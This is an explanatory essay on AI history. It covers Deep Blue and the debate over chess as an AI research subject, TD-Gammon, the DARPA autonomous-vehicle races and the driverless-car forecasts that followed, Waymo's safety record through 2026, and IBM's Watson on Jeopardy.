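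Later results supported their choice. At the 1980 world championship, Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with circuits built for chess, tied with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. Cray Blitz's programmers gave up selective search when they got access to a supercomputer, and the program won the 1983 championship. But selective programs could still do well. Marsland's own, Awit, tied for second place in New York that year.

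Ensmenger writes that the performance of minimax programs rose linearly with computing power. The number of positions a program can examine does rise this way, but search depth grows much more slowly. Even in alpha-beta's best case, each additional half-move multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 38, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about four half-moves deeper. Those extra half-moves still reliably won games, and computer manufacturers supplied much of the added speed without effort from programmers. Someone who made a program 10% faster could expect a better result at the next tournament, while someone trying to make a program learn might have nothing to enter for years.

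### Deep Blue

*Deep Blue System Overview*, by Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, calls a chess computer of world-championship level one of the oldest "Grand Challenge" problems in computer science. Work on Deep Blue took twelve years. It began in 1985 as a one-person student project at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. The project produced Deep Thought, a machine of grandmaster strength, in 1988 and moved to IBM in 1989. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second in 1980. Deep Blue is usually said to have examined 200 million, or 1,250 times as many.

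The 1997 machine had 30 parallel processors, each controlling 16 custom chips, for a total of 480. The chips generated moves and evaluated positions in their circuits, which made them very fast but limited them to chess. The builders' 2002 paper gives a lower average speed of 126 million positions a second for the longer searches of the match, with speeds near 200 million in quiet positions. Accounts of the search depth disagree more. Ensmenger gives an average of 17 to 18 half-moves in one passage and six to eight full moves in another. The builders reported that a three-minute search covered every line to about 12 half-moves and followed some forcing lines much further.

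Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. According to Hoekenga, its evaluation function considered up to 8,000 features of a position, and the team set most of them by hand with advice from grandmasters. For example, the function gave credit for a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns), less if an enemy pawn blocked the file, and less again if another piece protected that pawn. Grandmasters, mainly Joel Benjamin, chose about 4,000 positions for the opening book. The team adjusted the book to favour positions the machine handled well and openings that Kasparov was likely to play. A database gave perfect play for every position with five or fewer pieces, but no game in the match reached such a position.

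Hsu had earlier hoped to rely much less on experts. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a set of conference panel statements, he reported that chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without much benefit, and had sometimes made it worse. He wanted experts to name the important features, and most of the weights to be set using statistics from recorded games. By 1997 the team was again adjusting weights by hand whenever practice games exposed a problem. Nearly everything that made Deep Blue exceptional was therefore specialised engineering.

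Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In May 1997 he won the first game of the rematch. In the second, he offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, and Deep Blue declined it. Kasparov resigned in a position that spectators later showed he could have drawn. Three draws followed, and he lost the sixth game in 19 moves after an error in the opening. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

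Six games are too few to establish which player was stronger. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. The result did show that the machine could compete with the world champion. Kasparov asked for a rematch, but IBM dismantled the machine, so nobody could test it against other opponents or with some of its parts removed.

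### Prizes, cost and publicity

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a three-stage prize for computer chess in 1980. Belle's designers, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, received $5,000 in 1983 when their machine earned a US master's rating. Deep Thought won $10,000 in 1989 for reaching a rating of 2500, close to grandmaster level. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) reported that the Deep Blue team received the final prize of $100,000 in the summer of 1997. The conditions specified a level of play but not a method, so entrants had no financial reason to prefer an approach that might work outside chess.

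The whole Fredkin Prize was small compared with the purse IBM put up for the 1997 match, which was $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. IBM's total spending is uncertain, but *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (van Gelder, 1997) puts it at millions of dollars and dozens of expert-years. IBM itself estimated that its publicity campaign produced more than three billion "impressions", each of which is one person seeing or hearing about Deep Blue once. That figure does not show how many more computers IBM sold. The publicity did last, however. Hoekenga cites a marketing survey from three years later that ranked Deep Blue level with Batman as a celebrity.

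### Did chess distort AI research?

A month after the match, John McCarthy complained in *Science* that the contest for speed had spoiled chess as a subject for research. His review, *AI as Sport* (1997), took up the old comparison between chess and the fruit fly. Computer chess, he wrote, had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which he thought showed how little anyone understood about intelligence.

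McCarthy named three features of human play that he believed programs would need for harder problems:

- People consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but their successors stopped in about 1969.
- People reason by analogy. An early Soviet program that had found a move to be bad would reject the same move in a similar position, unless something relevant had changed. Programmers abandoned this as well, and later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
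- People divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts interact. On a board 32 squares wide, McCarthy thought, people would play almost as well as usual, while the programs would be unable to search deeply.

McCarthy said that programmers had abandoned only the first two. The third is also his weakest example. Eight years earlier, in his talk *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) had said that human chess players treat a position as a whole, and that dividing the board is vital only in Go.

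Other critics made similar charges. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) described how chess had lost its prominence as an application of AI, and thought it unfortunate that the field had found such a powerful idea so early. Mikhail Donskoy had helped write Kaissa, the first world computer chess champion. Thompson (1990), one of Belle's designers, hoped that Go would succeed as the fruit fly of AI "where chess has failed". Ensmenger goes furthest, arguing that brute-force chess distracted AI researchers from more productive lines of work and that minimax search came to dominate AI research.

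Little evidence supports this broader charge. Chess cannot have taken much public research money. McCarthy recalled that in the 1970s he explained to an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, how a student's chess program contributed to pattern recognition in general. The official accepted the point but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support. On the 1991 panel, David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International also remarked on the lack of funding for chess. IBM did spend heavily, but it wanted publicity and might not otherwise have spent the money on basic research.

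Other researchers do not seem to have paid much attention to chess either. According to the introduction to the panel, the AI community did not appreciate computer chess, and Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the checkers program Chinook, said that it had become a separate field of little interest to AI researchers. Since most AI researchers ignored computer chess, it is unlikely to have misled them. In the 1980s, many of them were building expert systems, which relied on rules taken from human specialists and had little in common with chess machines.

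The evidence that tournaments narrowed computer chess itself is better. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) observed that most strong programs still relied mainly on ideas from the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, wrote that full search had been so successful that "little else has been tried". Schaeffer listed neglected problems, including how errors in a program's knowledge interact with its search. The clearest case is the method of analogies, the second item on McCarthy's list. Tony Marsland told the panel that nobody had significantly improved it in 15 years and that no serious chess program had tried even a simple form of it.

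It is harder to show that this neglect held AI back, because some of the human-like methods might have failed anyway. In 1974 Hans Berliner, a chess programmer at Carnegie Mellon, published a position that he thought showed why programs needed overall plans. White could win by walking the king around a chain of pawns, but a program searching five half-moves ahead would not find this plan. In 1989 McCarthy asked competitors at the world championship to try the position on their machines. All the programs solved it by search in three to twenty seconds. McCarthy replied, correctly, that a person solves it far more simply, by noticing that the black king has to stay near a dangerous pawn, so most of its moves do not matter. But chess programmers no longer needed such a method to solve the problem.

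Levinson was trying his own alternative, a program called Morph that learned patterns from its games and looked only one half-move ahead. When the panel met, Morph had been running for three months, and he could report only encouraging signs. Two decades after Deep Blue, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but it used computing power that nobody had in 1991. More work on learning in the 1980s might have led to that result sooner, or to many weak programs.

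Critics and defenders did agree on one remedy, changing the rules. McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical personal computers. Wilkins suggested announcing the rules of a new game at the start of each match so that nobody could tune an evaluation function in advance.

### What carried over from chess

Deep Blue could only play chess, but some of the techniques behind machines like it spread. Wilkins credited chess with search methods, including alpha-beta and iterative deepening, and with ways of building databases by working through every possible position. Schaeffer agreed that iterative deepening was useful for other search problems but doubted that the results justified the effort. Marsland reported that search was increasingly used in planning and problem-solving, but that alpha-beta was still used mainly in game programs.

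Computer chess research most directly benefited another board game, checkers. Schaeffer's program Chinook combined search methods from chess with a database of all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. In 1994 it drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the world checkers champion, who then withdrew because of illness. In 2007 Schaeffer's team used the same combination to prove that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The general search enhancements listed in *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) also came largely from chess, but this is still transfer between games.

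Van Gelder reported that IBM advertised wider benefits from Deep Blue, saying that the computer behind it, the RS/6000 SP, would be used in traffic control and internet services. But the SP was a general-purpose product that IBM had adapted for chess, so its other uses are not evidence that chess research transferred to other fields. The custom chess chips, which did most of the computation in the match, had no such uses.

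Hans Berliner told Peterson that the message from chess, that brute force is a practical way of doing things, was "profound and widely applicable". Programmers had spent years trying to give computers human judgment about chess, but faster computers with simpler methods had overtaken their programs. That was a useful warning for the rest of AI, but researchers working on language or vision still had to work out what to search through and how to score the result.

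### The backgammon program that taught itself

Gerald Tesauro, who worked at the same IBM research centre as the Deep Blue team, built the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. It used a neural network, a web of simple units with adjustable connections, to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. The network started with random connections and improved by playing against itself.

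The letters TD stand for "temporal difference". The idea is that an estimate made later in a game is usually better than an earlier one, because more of the game has been decided. After each move, the program therefore shifts its previous estimate slightly towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated chance of winning from position s, s′ is the next position, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1 and the program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, then at 0.60 one move later, it raises the first estimate to 0.51. At the end of the game, the result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, replaces V(s′). Over a great many games, the results come to affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. In a neural network, each correction also changes the estimates for similar positions the program has never seen.

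This procedure is not specific to backgammon and can be tried on any task that produces a sequence of situations and a final score, although Tesauro's later versions added some hand-made features and a shallow search. Observers in 1997 still had reasons to regard TD-Gammon as a special case. Peterson called backgammon the one major success for automated learning in games and reported that the approach had generally worked less well in chess, checkers and Go. Tesauro's program seemed to benefit from the dice, which forced it to explore all kinds of positions. Brian Sheppard, who was writing a rival program, pointed out that human experts could bring about situations that never arise when a program plays only itself.

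Other backgammon programmers quickly copied TD-Gammon's method of training a neural network through self-play, and by 1997 several of their programs ranked among the world's top 20 players. TD-Gammon got far less publicity than Deep Blue, but its method lasted longer. AlphaZero later combined self-play and a neural network with search. The more famous of the two IBM projects in 1997 was therefore the worse guide to later AI, though recognizing this at the time would have taken unusual foresight, since the best attempts to apply learning to chess were still far behind.

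### What people concluded

Chess programmers had disagreed for years about when a machine would beat the best human players. At an ACM panel in 1984, someone asked when a computer would be the unassailed expert on chess. Newborn said in five years, two other programmers said around the end of the century, and Marsland said never, or not until people knew the limits of human skill. In 1989 McCarthy thought a program might beat the champion in 1992. In 1991 Schaeffer expected existing methods to fall short for a long time, and thought even a machine a thousand times faster would be lost in some positions. Deep Blue won in 1997 with essentially those methods. Some of these leading experts had predicted the win too early and others too late.

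Another error was to assume that a champion program would need general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Kasparov used similar reasoning in 1989 to conclude that no computer would beat him. Hoekenga quotes him as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible.

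Hofstadter gave up his prediction in 1996. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, and he compared a chess machine to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings. The article Ensmenger cites for the remark appeared that year, when Deep Blue had won a game from Kasparov but lost the match, although Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to the 1997 victory. Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind, though the change may look like the AI effect. He had made a definite claim about what chess required, and a machine with no general intelligence had shown that it was wrong.

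Some journalists drew much larger conclusions. Before the match, *Newsweek* called it "The Brain's Last Stand". Afterwards, in a *Weekly Standard* article titled "Be Afraid", the columnist Charles Krauthammer compared the machine to an ape that had just straightened its back and made its first arrow. Researchers were mostly calmer, because they had watched the programs improve for years. Drew McDermott of Yale called Deep Blue "a little bit intelligent". His colleague David Gelernter doubted that any machine would ever be conscious, though a chess match has little bearing on that question.

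Nobody surveyed AI researchers' expectations around 1997, so it is impossible to say how typical these views were. The philosopher Tim van Gelder sought a middle position between what he called alarmists and deflationists, who saw Deep Blue as only an overgrown cash register. IBM, which did not want to seem to have created something dangerous, was among the deflationists. Van Gelder argued that Deep Blue was intelligent in one formal domain, where the rules settle everything that matters, and had no common sense at all. He expected researchers to solve common sense eventually, but since even chess had taken decades longer than predicted, he thought it "may well take centuries". His main example of common sense was ordinary conversation, and a program that could hold one was publicly available 25 years later.

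## The DARPA driving races and driverless car forecasts, 2004 to 2026

By 2002 the US military had paid for more than a decade of research on driverless vehicles but had only a few slow, clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Congress wanted a third of the forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon's DARPA decided to try a public race with a cash prize. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, name Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as one of the agency's inspirations. Unlike chess, driving was something people wanted machines to do for practical reasons, so a car that did well in the race would already be doing part of a useful job.

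### The three races

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 52 miles of streets on a former air base |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Teams that entered | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5 | 6, three of them without human help |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 53 min | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), 4 h 10 min |

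In the desert races, each vehicle had to drive itself over the whole course within ten hours. DARPA revealed the exact route only two hours before the start, and in 2005 it closed the area to teams more than two months before the race. The first race, in 2004, looked like a fiasco. One vehicle hit a fence, and another went into reverse after reaching some sagebrush. In the second race, nineteen months later, all but one of the starters went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. DARPA (2006) told Congress that four of the five finishers had met the time limit. The fifth, a 15-ton truck, stopped overnight and finished the next morning.

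The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic. The cars had to obey California's driving rules while sharing the road with one another and about 50 human-driven cars. They had to park, merge, take turns at junctions and find a way around blocked roads.

The races were cheap for the government. Staging the first cost about $13 million, according to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), and DARPA's director estimated that the teams' unpaid research was worth at least four or five times that. The 2005 race cost $7.8 million plus the prize. The Future of Things (2007) reported that the agency also gave 11 teams up to $1 million each for development in 2007. Universities and corporate sponsors paid for much of the rest, so the full cost is unknown.

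### How the winning cars drove

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders on its roof. A laser range finder, or lidar, measures distance by timing the reflection of a pulse of light. Each of Stanley's lasers scanned a line across the ground up to 25 metres ahead. As the car moved, these lines swept over the terrain, and the software combined the scans into a map of where the car could drive.

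The lasers' 25-metre view was too short for high speed, so the team added a camera. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, then looked for similar ground further away. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (*Stanley*, 2006) estimate that without the camera the car would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to one of Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles.

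To stay on its chosen path, Stanley used a short steering formula:

steering angle = ψ + arctan(k × x ÷ u)

Here ψ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the car's sideways distance from the path, u is its speed, and k sets how sharply the car corrects. With k = 1, a car half a metre off the path adds a correction of about 3 degrees at 10 metres per second and nearly 6 degrees at 5 metres per second.

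DARPA gave every team a route file with 2,935 points, each with a speed limit and the width of the permitted corridor. Stanley therefore didn't have to plan its route, but it still had to find the road within the corridor. On the most difficult mountain pass, it drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line, and its team suspected that following the centre line would have wrecked it.

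Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, had 17 sensors, including a rotating lidar that measured distances in every direction. DARPA supplied a digital road map, and the software added a grid of fixed obstacles and a list of moving vehicles with their predicted paths. It then generated many possible paths for the next few seconds, scored each for smoothness and for distance from obstacles and the lane centre, and chose the best. At junctions, Boss recorded when each vehicle reached its stop line and gave way to those that had arrived earlier. If no vehicle moved for ten seconds, it crept forward at no more than 5 miles per hour.

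### What the rules left out

The competitors were the only moving objects on the desert course, and when one caught up with another, officials stopped the slower vehicle. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. The Urban Challenge had traffic but no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper queues. Boss barely distinguished between kinds of object, so it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

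Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), who built Boss, warned in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that developers could too easily "teach to the test" and produce a car that passed every trial but failed in varied real-world conditions. They also knew of no method for proving that such a car was safe.

Because the desert route was secret and the traffic was unscripted, teams could not easily win by tuning a car to the course. Much of what they built was useful for ordinary driving, whereas Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess.

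### From the races to an industry

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, Boss's technical director, joined him and later ran the project. It became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Other members of the Boss team founded competitors. Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI, in which Ford promised to invest $1 billion, and Dave Ferguson co-founded the delivery company Nuro. Urmson left Google and co-founded Aurora, which makes driverless trucks.

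Equipment also spread between teams. A small team from Morgan Hill, California, entered the 2005 race with a rotating lidar it had designed. The team completed only 26 miles, but its members owned the company Velodyne, which developed the lidar into the main sensor on Boss two years later.

In 2014, DARPA conceded that the races' effect on the industry was hard to quantify. Google hired the first leaders of its driverless car project from the two winning teams, which is more direct evidence of transfer than chess produced. Google might still have built a driverless car without the races.

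### The forecasts

Some experts had been too pessimistic before the races. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules. Three years later, DARPA required cars to make this turn to qualify for the Urban Challenge.

Later forecasts from companies and officials mostly erred in the other direction.

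| Forecaster | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2000 | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | Missed |
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people able to experience driverless cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents got rides in 2017, with staff at the wheel; a service without staff opened to the public there in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several models with commercially viable autonomous driving by 2020 | Its 2020 models still needed an attentive driver |
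| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world by 2025 | Services in a limited number of cities, mainly in the US and China |
| Ford, 2016 | A high-volume driverless car in a ride service by 2021 | Never launched; Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Almost none by 2021 |
| Philip Hammond, UK chancellor, 2017 | Fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | No public service by then; Parliament passed the main law in 2024 |
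| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service opened in Austin in 2025 |

These forecasts are well-known ones, not a random sample, and people remember the misses best. Several were also company targets announced by people with cars or shares to sell. Brin's forecast was the closest, partly because he promised less than the others.

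Little evidence connects these dates to the races. Congress set its target before the first race. The Boss team wrote in 2009 that the question was no longer whether vehicles would become autonomous but when, and gave no date. Most of the commercial forecasts came after Google had shown its cars on public roads, and Musk based his on Tesla's own computers and the cars it had already sold. The races contributed indirectly by training the people who gave those later demonstrations.

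Knowing the races well did not guarantee a good forecast either. In 2015 Urmson said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence, which gave them about four and a half years. In 2016 he told an audience in Texas that driverless cars might take three years or thirty to arrive, depending on the place. This forecast was better, because the cars first came into use on easy streets in dry weather.

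### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose a driverless car completes 99% of its trips without a failure that requires human help. A passenger who takes two trips a day would experience a failure about every seven weeks. The chance of that passenger going a whole year without one is 0.99^730, or about one in 1,500. A fleet giving 500,000 rides a week would have failures on 5,000 of them.

Human drivers set a much higher standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers in four American cities have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. If a trip is five miles long, that is one crash in about 49,000 trips, a success rate of 99.998%. Most failures of a driverless car would not be crashes, since the car can often stop. But if one failure in ten ended in a crash, a car that succeeds on 99% of trips would still crash about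 50 times as often as people.

The result of a single race doesn't show which of these two levels of reliability a car has. The 99% car would almost certainly finish one race, and it would complete 100 demonstration rides in a row more than a third of the time. Stanley's test record shows how little reliability a win required. In July 2005 it averaged 20 miles between serious failures, which, if failures came at random, gave it about one chance in 700 of finishing the 132-mile course. It drove its last 418 test miles before the qualifying event without a serious failure. That was enough to win, but a taxi covers the same distance in a few days.

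The remaining failures are hard to remove because they have so many different causes. A car might handle every ordinary situation perfectly but fail on 1% of trips because of 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring on one trip in a million. To match the human figure, engineers would have to deal with all but 20 of them. Boss drove about 3,000 kilometres in development and competition, equivalent to some 370 five-mile trips, and would have met three or four of these situations. The failure numbers are invented, and real engineers can use simulation and solve similar cases together. But the example shows why turning an impressive demonstration into a public service took so much longer than building the demonstration.

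Actual accidents followed this pattern. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Investigators found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing in such places. In San Francisco in 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never recovered.

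Rare situations delayed driverless cars, as did the need to pay for expensive vehicles, map each city and get permission to operate. These obstacles did not stop the technology from working in the end. The races gave good reason to expect driverless cars but almost no information about when they would arrive, because the races tested how cars handled common situations and the date depended on rare ones. The races did turn out to be a first step toward driverless cars, though the first-step fallacy warns against assuming this of early successes.

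### Waymo in late 2026

The missed deadlines encouraged some people to dismiss the technology. In October 2022, *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran an article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". By then, Waymo had been giving driverless rides to the public in Phoenix for two years. It gave about 250,000 paid rides a week in 2025, according to R&D World, and more than half a million a week by November 2026, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

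Waymo says its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply roughly 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

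An outside study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) noted that Waymo did worse than people in Austin, one of the four cities studied. Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's main competitors because no other major operator publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

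Deaths are too rare to establish firmly whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers by that measure. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has only just driven that far in total, and Americans drive the same distance about every 45 minutes. Driverless cars are established in some cities, but they are not yet common in the sense that most of the forecasters meant.

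Driverless cars still have trouble with rare situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which *Fortune* counted as the second such stop that year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered them. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and its cars continued to run on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

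## Watson, Jeopardy and the move into medicine, 2007 to 2022

About ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, IBM's research division wanted another challenge that would attract as much scientific and popular interest. The challenge also had to be clearly connected to IBM's business, according to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010). David Ferrucci, who led the project, had proposed a computer that could play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and his team began work in 2007. In slides also titled *Building Watson*, Ferrucci (2010) listed "The Next Deep Blue" among the goals.

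IBM's business argument for Watson was that companies keep much of their knowledge in ordinary documents. A search engine returns a list of documents that contain the user's words. IBM wanted a system that would give an answer and estimate how likely that answer was to be right. It hoped to sell such systems for customer support, legal compliance and health care.

### The game and how IBM measured progress

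A *Jeopardy!* board has six categories and 30 clues, and each clue has a dollar value. After the host reads a clue, the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so a player has to judge when not to answer. Many clues are indirect. In one, Abraham Lincoln, writing as a blogger, complains that Secretary Chase has submitted something for the third time, and says he is accepting it. The answer is Chase's resignation.

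The range of subjects made it hard to prepare for the game by hand. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the IBM team found 2,500 different words for the type of thing the answer should be, such as "country", "river" or "maneuver". The 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues, so lists of rivers, presidents and other common types would have missed most clues. IBM's computer, Watson, could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

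IBM tracked progress by percentage answered, the share of clues the system chose to answer, and precision, the share of those answers that were right. If a system's best guess is right for 40 clues out of 100, answering all of them gives a precision of 40%. If its confidence scores perfectly separate right guesses from wrong ones and it answers only the 50 clues with the highest scores, it gets 40 right, a precision of 80%. If the scores are unrelated to whether a guess is right, precision stays at about 40% however few clues the system attempts.

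Winners of past games had typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues with 85% to 95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues with 92% precision. The team estimated that a computer would have to answer about 70% of the clues with more than 80% precision, taking about three seconds for each.

IBM's existing question-answering system fell far short of that level. Four people had worked on it for six years, and it was one of the best of its kind. After a four-week effort to adapt it to *Jeopardy!*, it answered 13% of clues correctly. Even on the 5% of clues for which its confidence was highest, its precision was only 47%. A system from Carnegie Mellon University also scored below 15%. By 2010 Watson could answer 70% of clues with about 85% precision, or roughly 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones for every 100 clues.

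### From clue to buzzer

Watson's design, called DeepQA, combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language and weighing evidence. Watson first analysed the question. One of the team's example clues was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Several programs parsed the sentence and looked for the word that the answer would replace. Here that word was "He", which showed only that the answer was male.

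Watson had no web access during play, so it then searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts. It extracted several hundred candidate answers from the results, including Nixon and Ford. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and later steps could not add it if it was missing. A quick filter cut the list to about 100 for slower analysis.

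To score the evidence, Watson searched again with each candidate answer added to the query. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Two programs, one that counted shared words and one that measured matching sequences of text, each gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third compared the logical structure of the clue and the passage. Nixon moved ahead because the clue asks who received the pardon.

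Watson used more than 50 programs to score candidate answers. One that checked dates ruled out Henry David Thoreau for a clue about a tax collector in 1594, because Thoreau was born in 1817. Others checked geography. For a clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest land border, simple search favoured Bolivia, because newspapers had often reported a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia. The geographical evidence helped Watson choose the correct answer, Argentina.

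Next, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. A statistical model ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the top one was right. The team had trained the model on old clues with known answers, so it learned how much weight to give each scoring program on each kind of clue.

Finally, Watson decided whether to buzz. If a clue is worth $800 and the probability of being right is p, answering gains an average of

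p × 800 − (1 − p) × 800

dollars. At a confidence of 0.75 this is a gain of $400, and at 0.4 it is a loss of $160. By this simple calculation Watson should answer whenever p is above one half, but the real decision also took account of the players' scores and the state of the game.

The strategy software was the part of Watson most specific to the quiz, and it would have no use in a hospital. Gerald Tesauro, who had built the backgammon program TD-Gammon, helped write it. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) describe a simulator of the game that they used to tune when Watson buzzed, which square it picked and how much it bet, which raised its chances of winning.

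### What the win required

A core team of about 20 researchers spent three years bringing Watson to its 2010 level. Ferrucci (2013) counted almost four years of work up to the match. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments, each averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time, for a total of about 1,250 years on a single processor. An early version needed two hours to answer one clue. Spreading the calculation across 2,500 processor cores cut this to three to five seconds.

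IBM and the show's producers agreed to exclude clues with pictures, sound or video, and clues that the host has to explain. They kept word puzzles, which made up only 2% to 3% of clues but usually filled a whole category. Missing a whole category could lose Watson the game, so it needed special processing for these puzzles.

In January 2011 Watson beat Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, in a match that aired the following month. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that AI experts called the win even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's. Ferrucci's team had cautioned in 2010 that one or two games are too few to measure how well a system answers questions, partly because large bets can decide the result. The team's tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence of what Watson could do.

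### Did Watson work on other questions?

In 2008, more than two years before the match, the team tested whether DeepQA worked on anything besides *Jeopardy!* by trying it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research evaluation for which IBM had designed its older system. TREC questions were simpler in form, and entrants had a week to answer 500 of them.

Without any changes, DeepQA got about 35% of the TREC questions right. Researchers from IBM and Carnegie Mellon spent a few weeks adapting it, adding components from their two older systems that recognised the types of answer TREC asked for and retraining the final ranking model on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60%, while neither of the older systems had reached 50%. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy was 51% before adaptation and 67% after, nearly the same as on *Jeopardy!* clues.

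These results are good evidence of transfer. The unadapted system's score rose by 16 points in two years, so work done mainly for the quiz also improved performance on a different set of questions. The adapted system did better than older systems on the task they were built for. Deep Blue could not have been given a comparable test, because its chips were designed for chess.

But the Jeopardy and TREC tasks were similar, since both consisted mostly of short factual questions. The adapted system also used parts that researchers had already tuned for TREC, and it needed questions with known answers for retraining. The team acknowledged that this was only one adaptation experiment.

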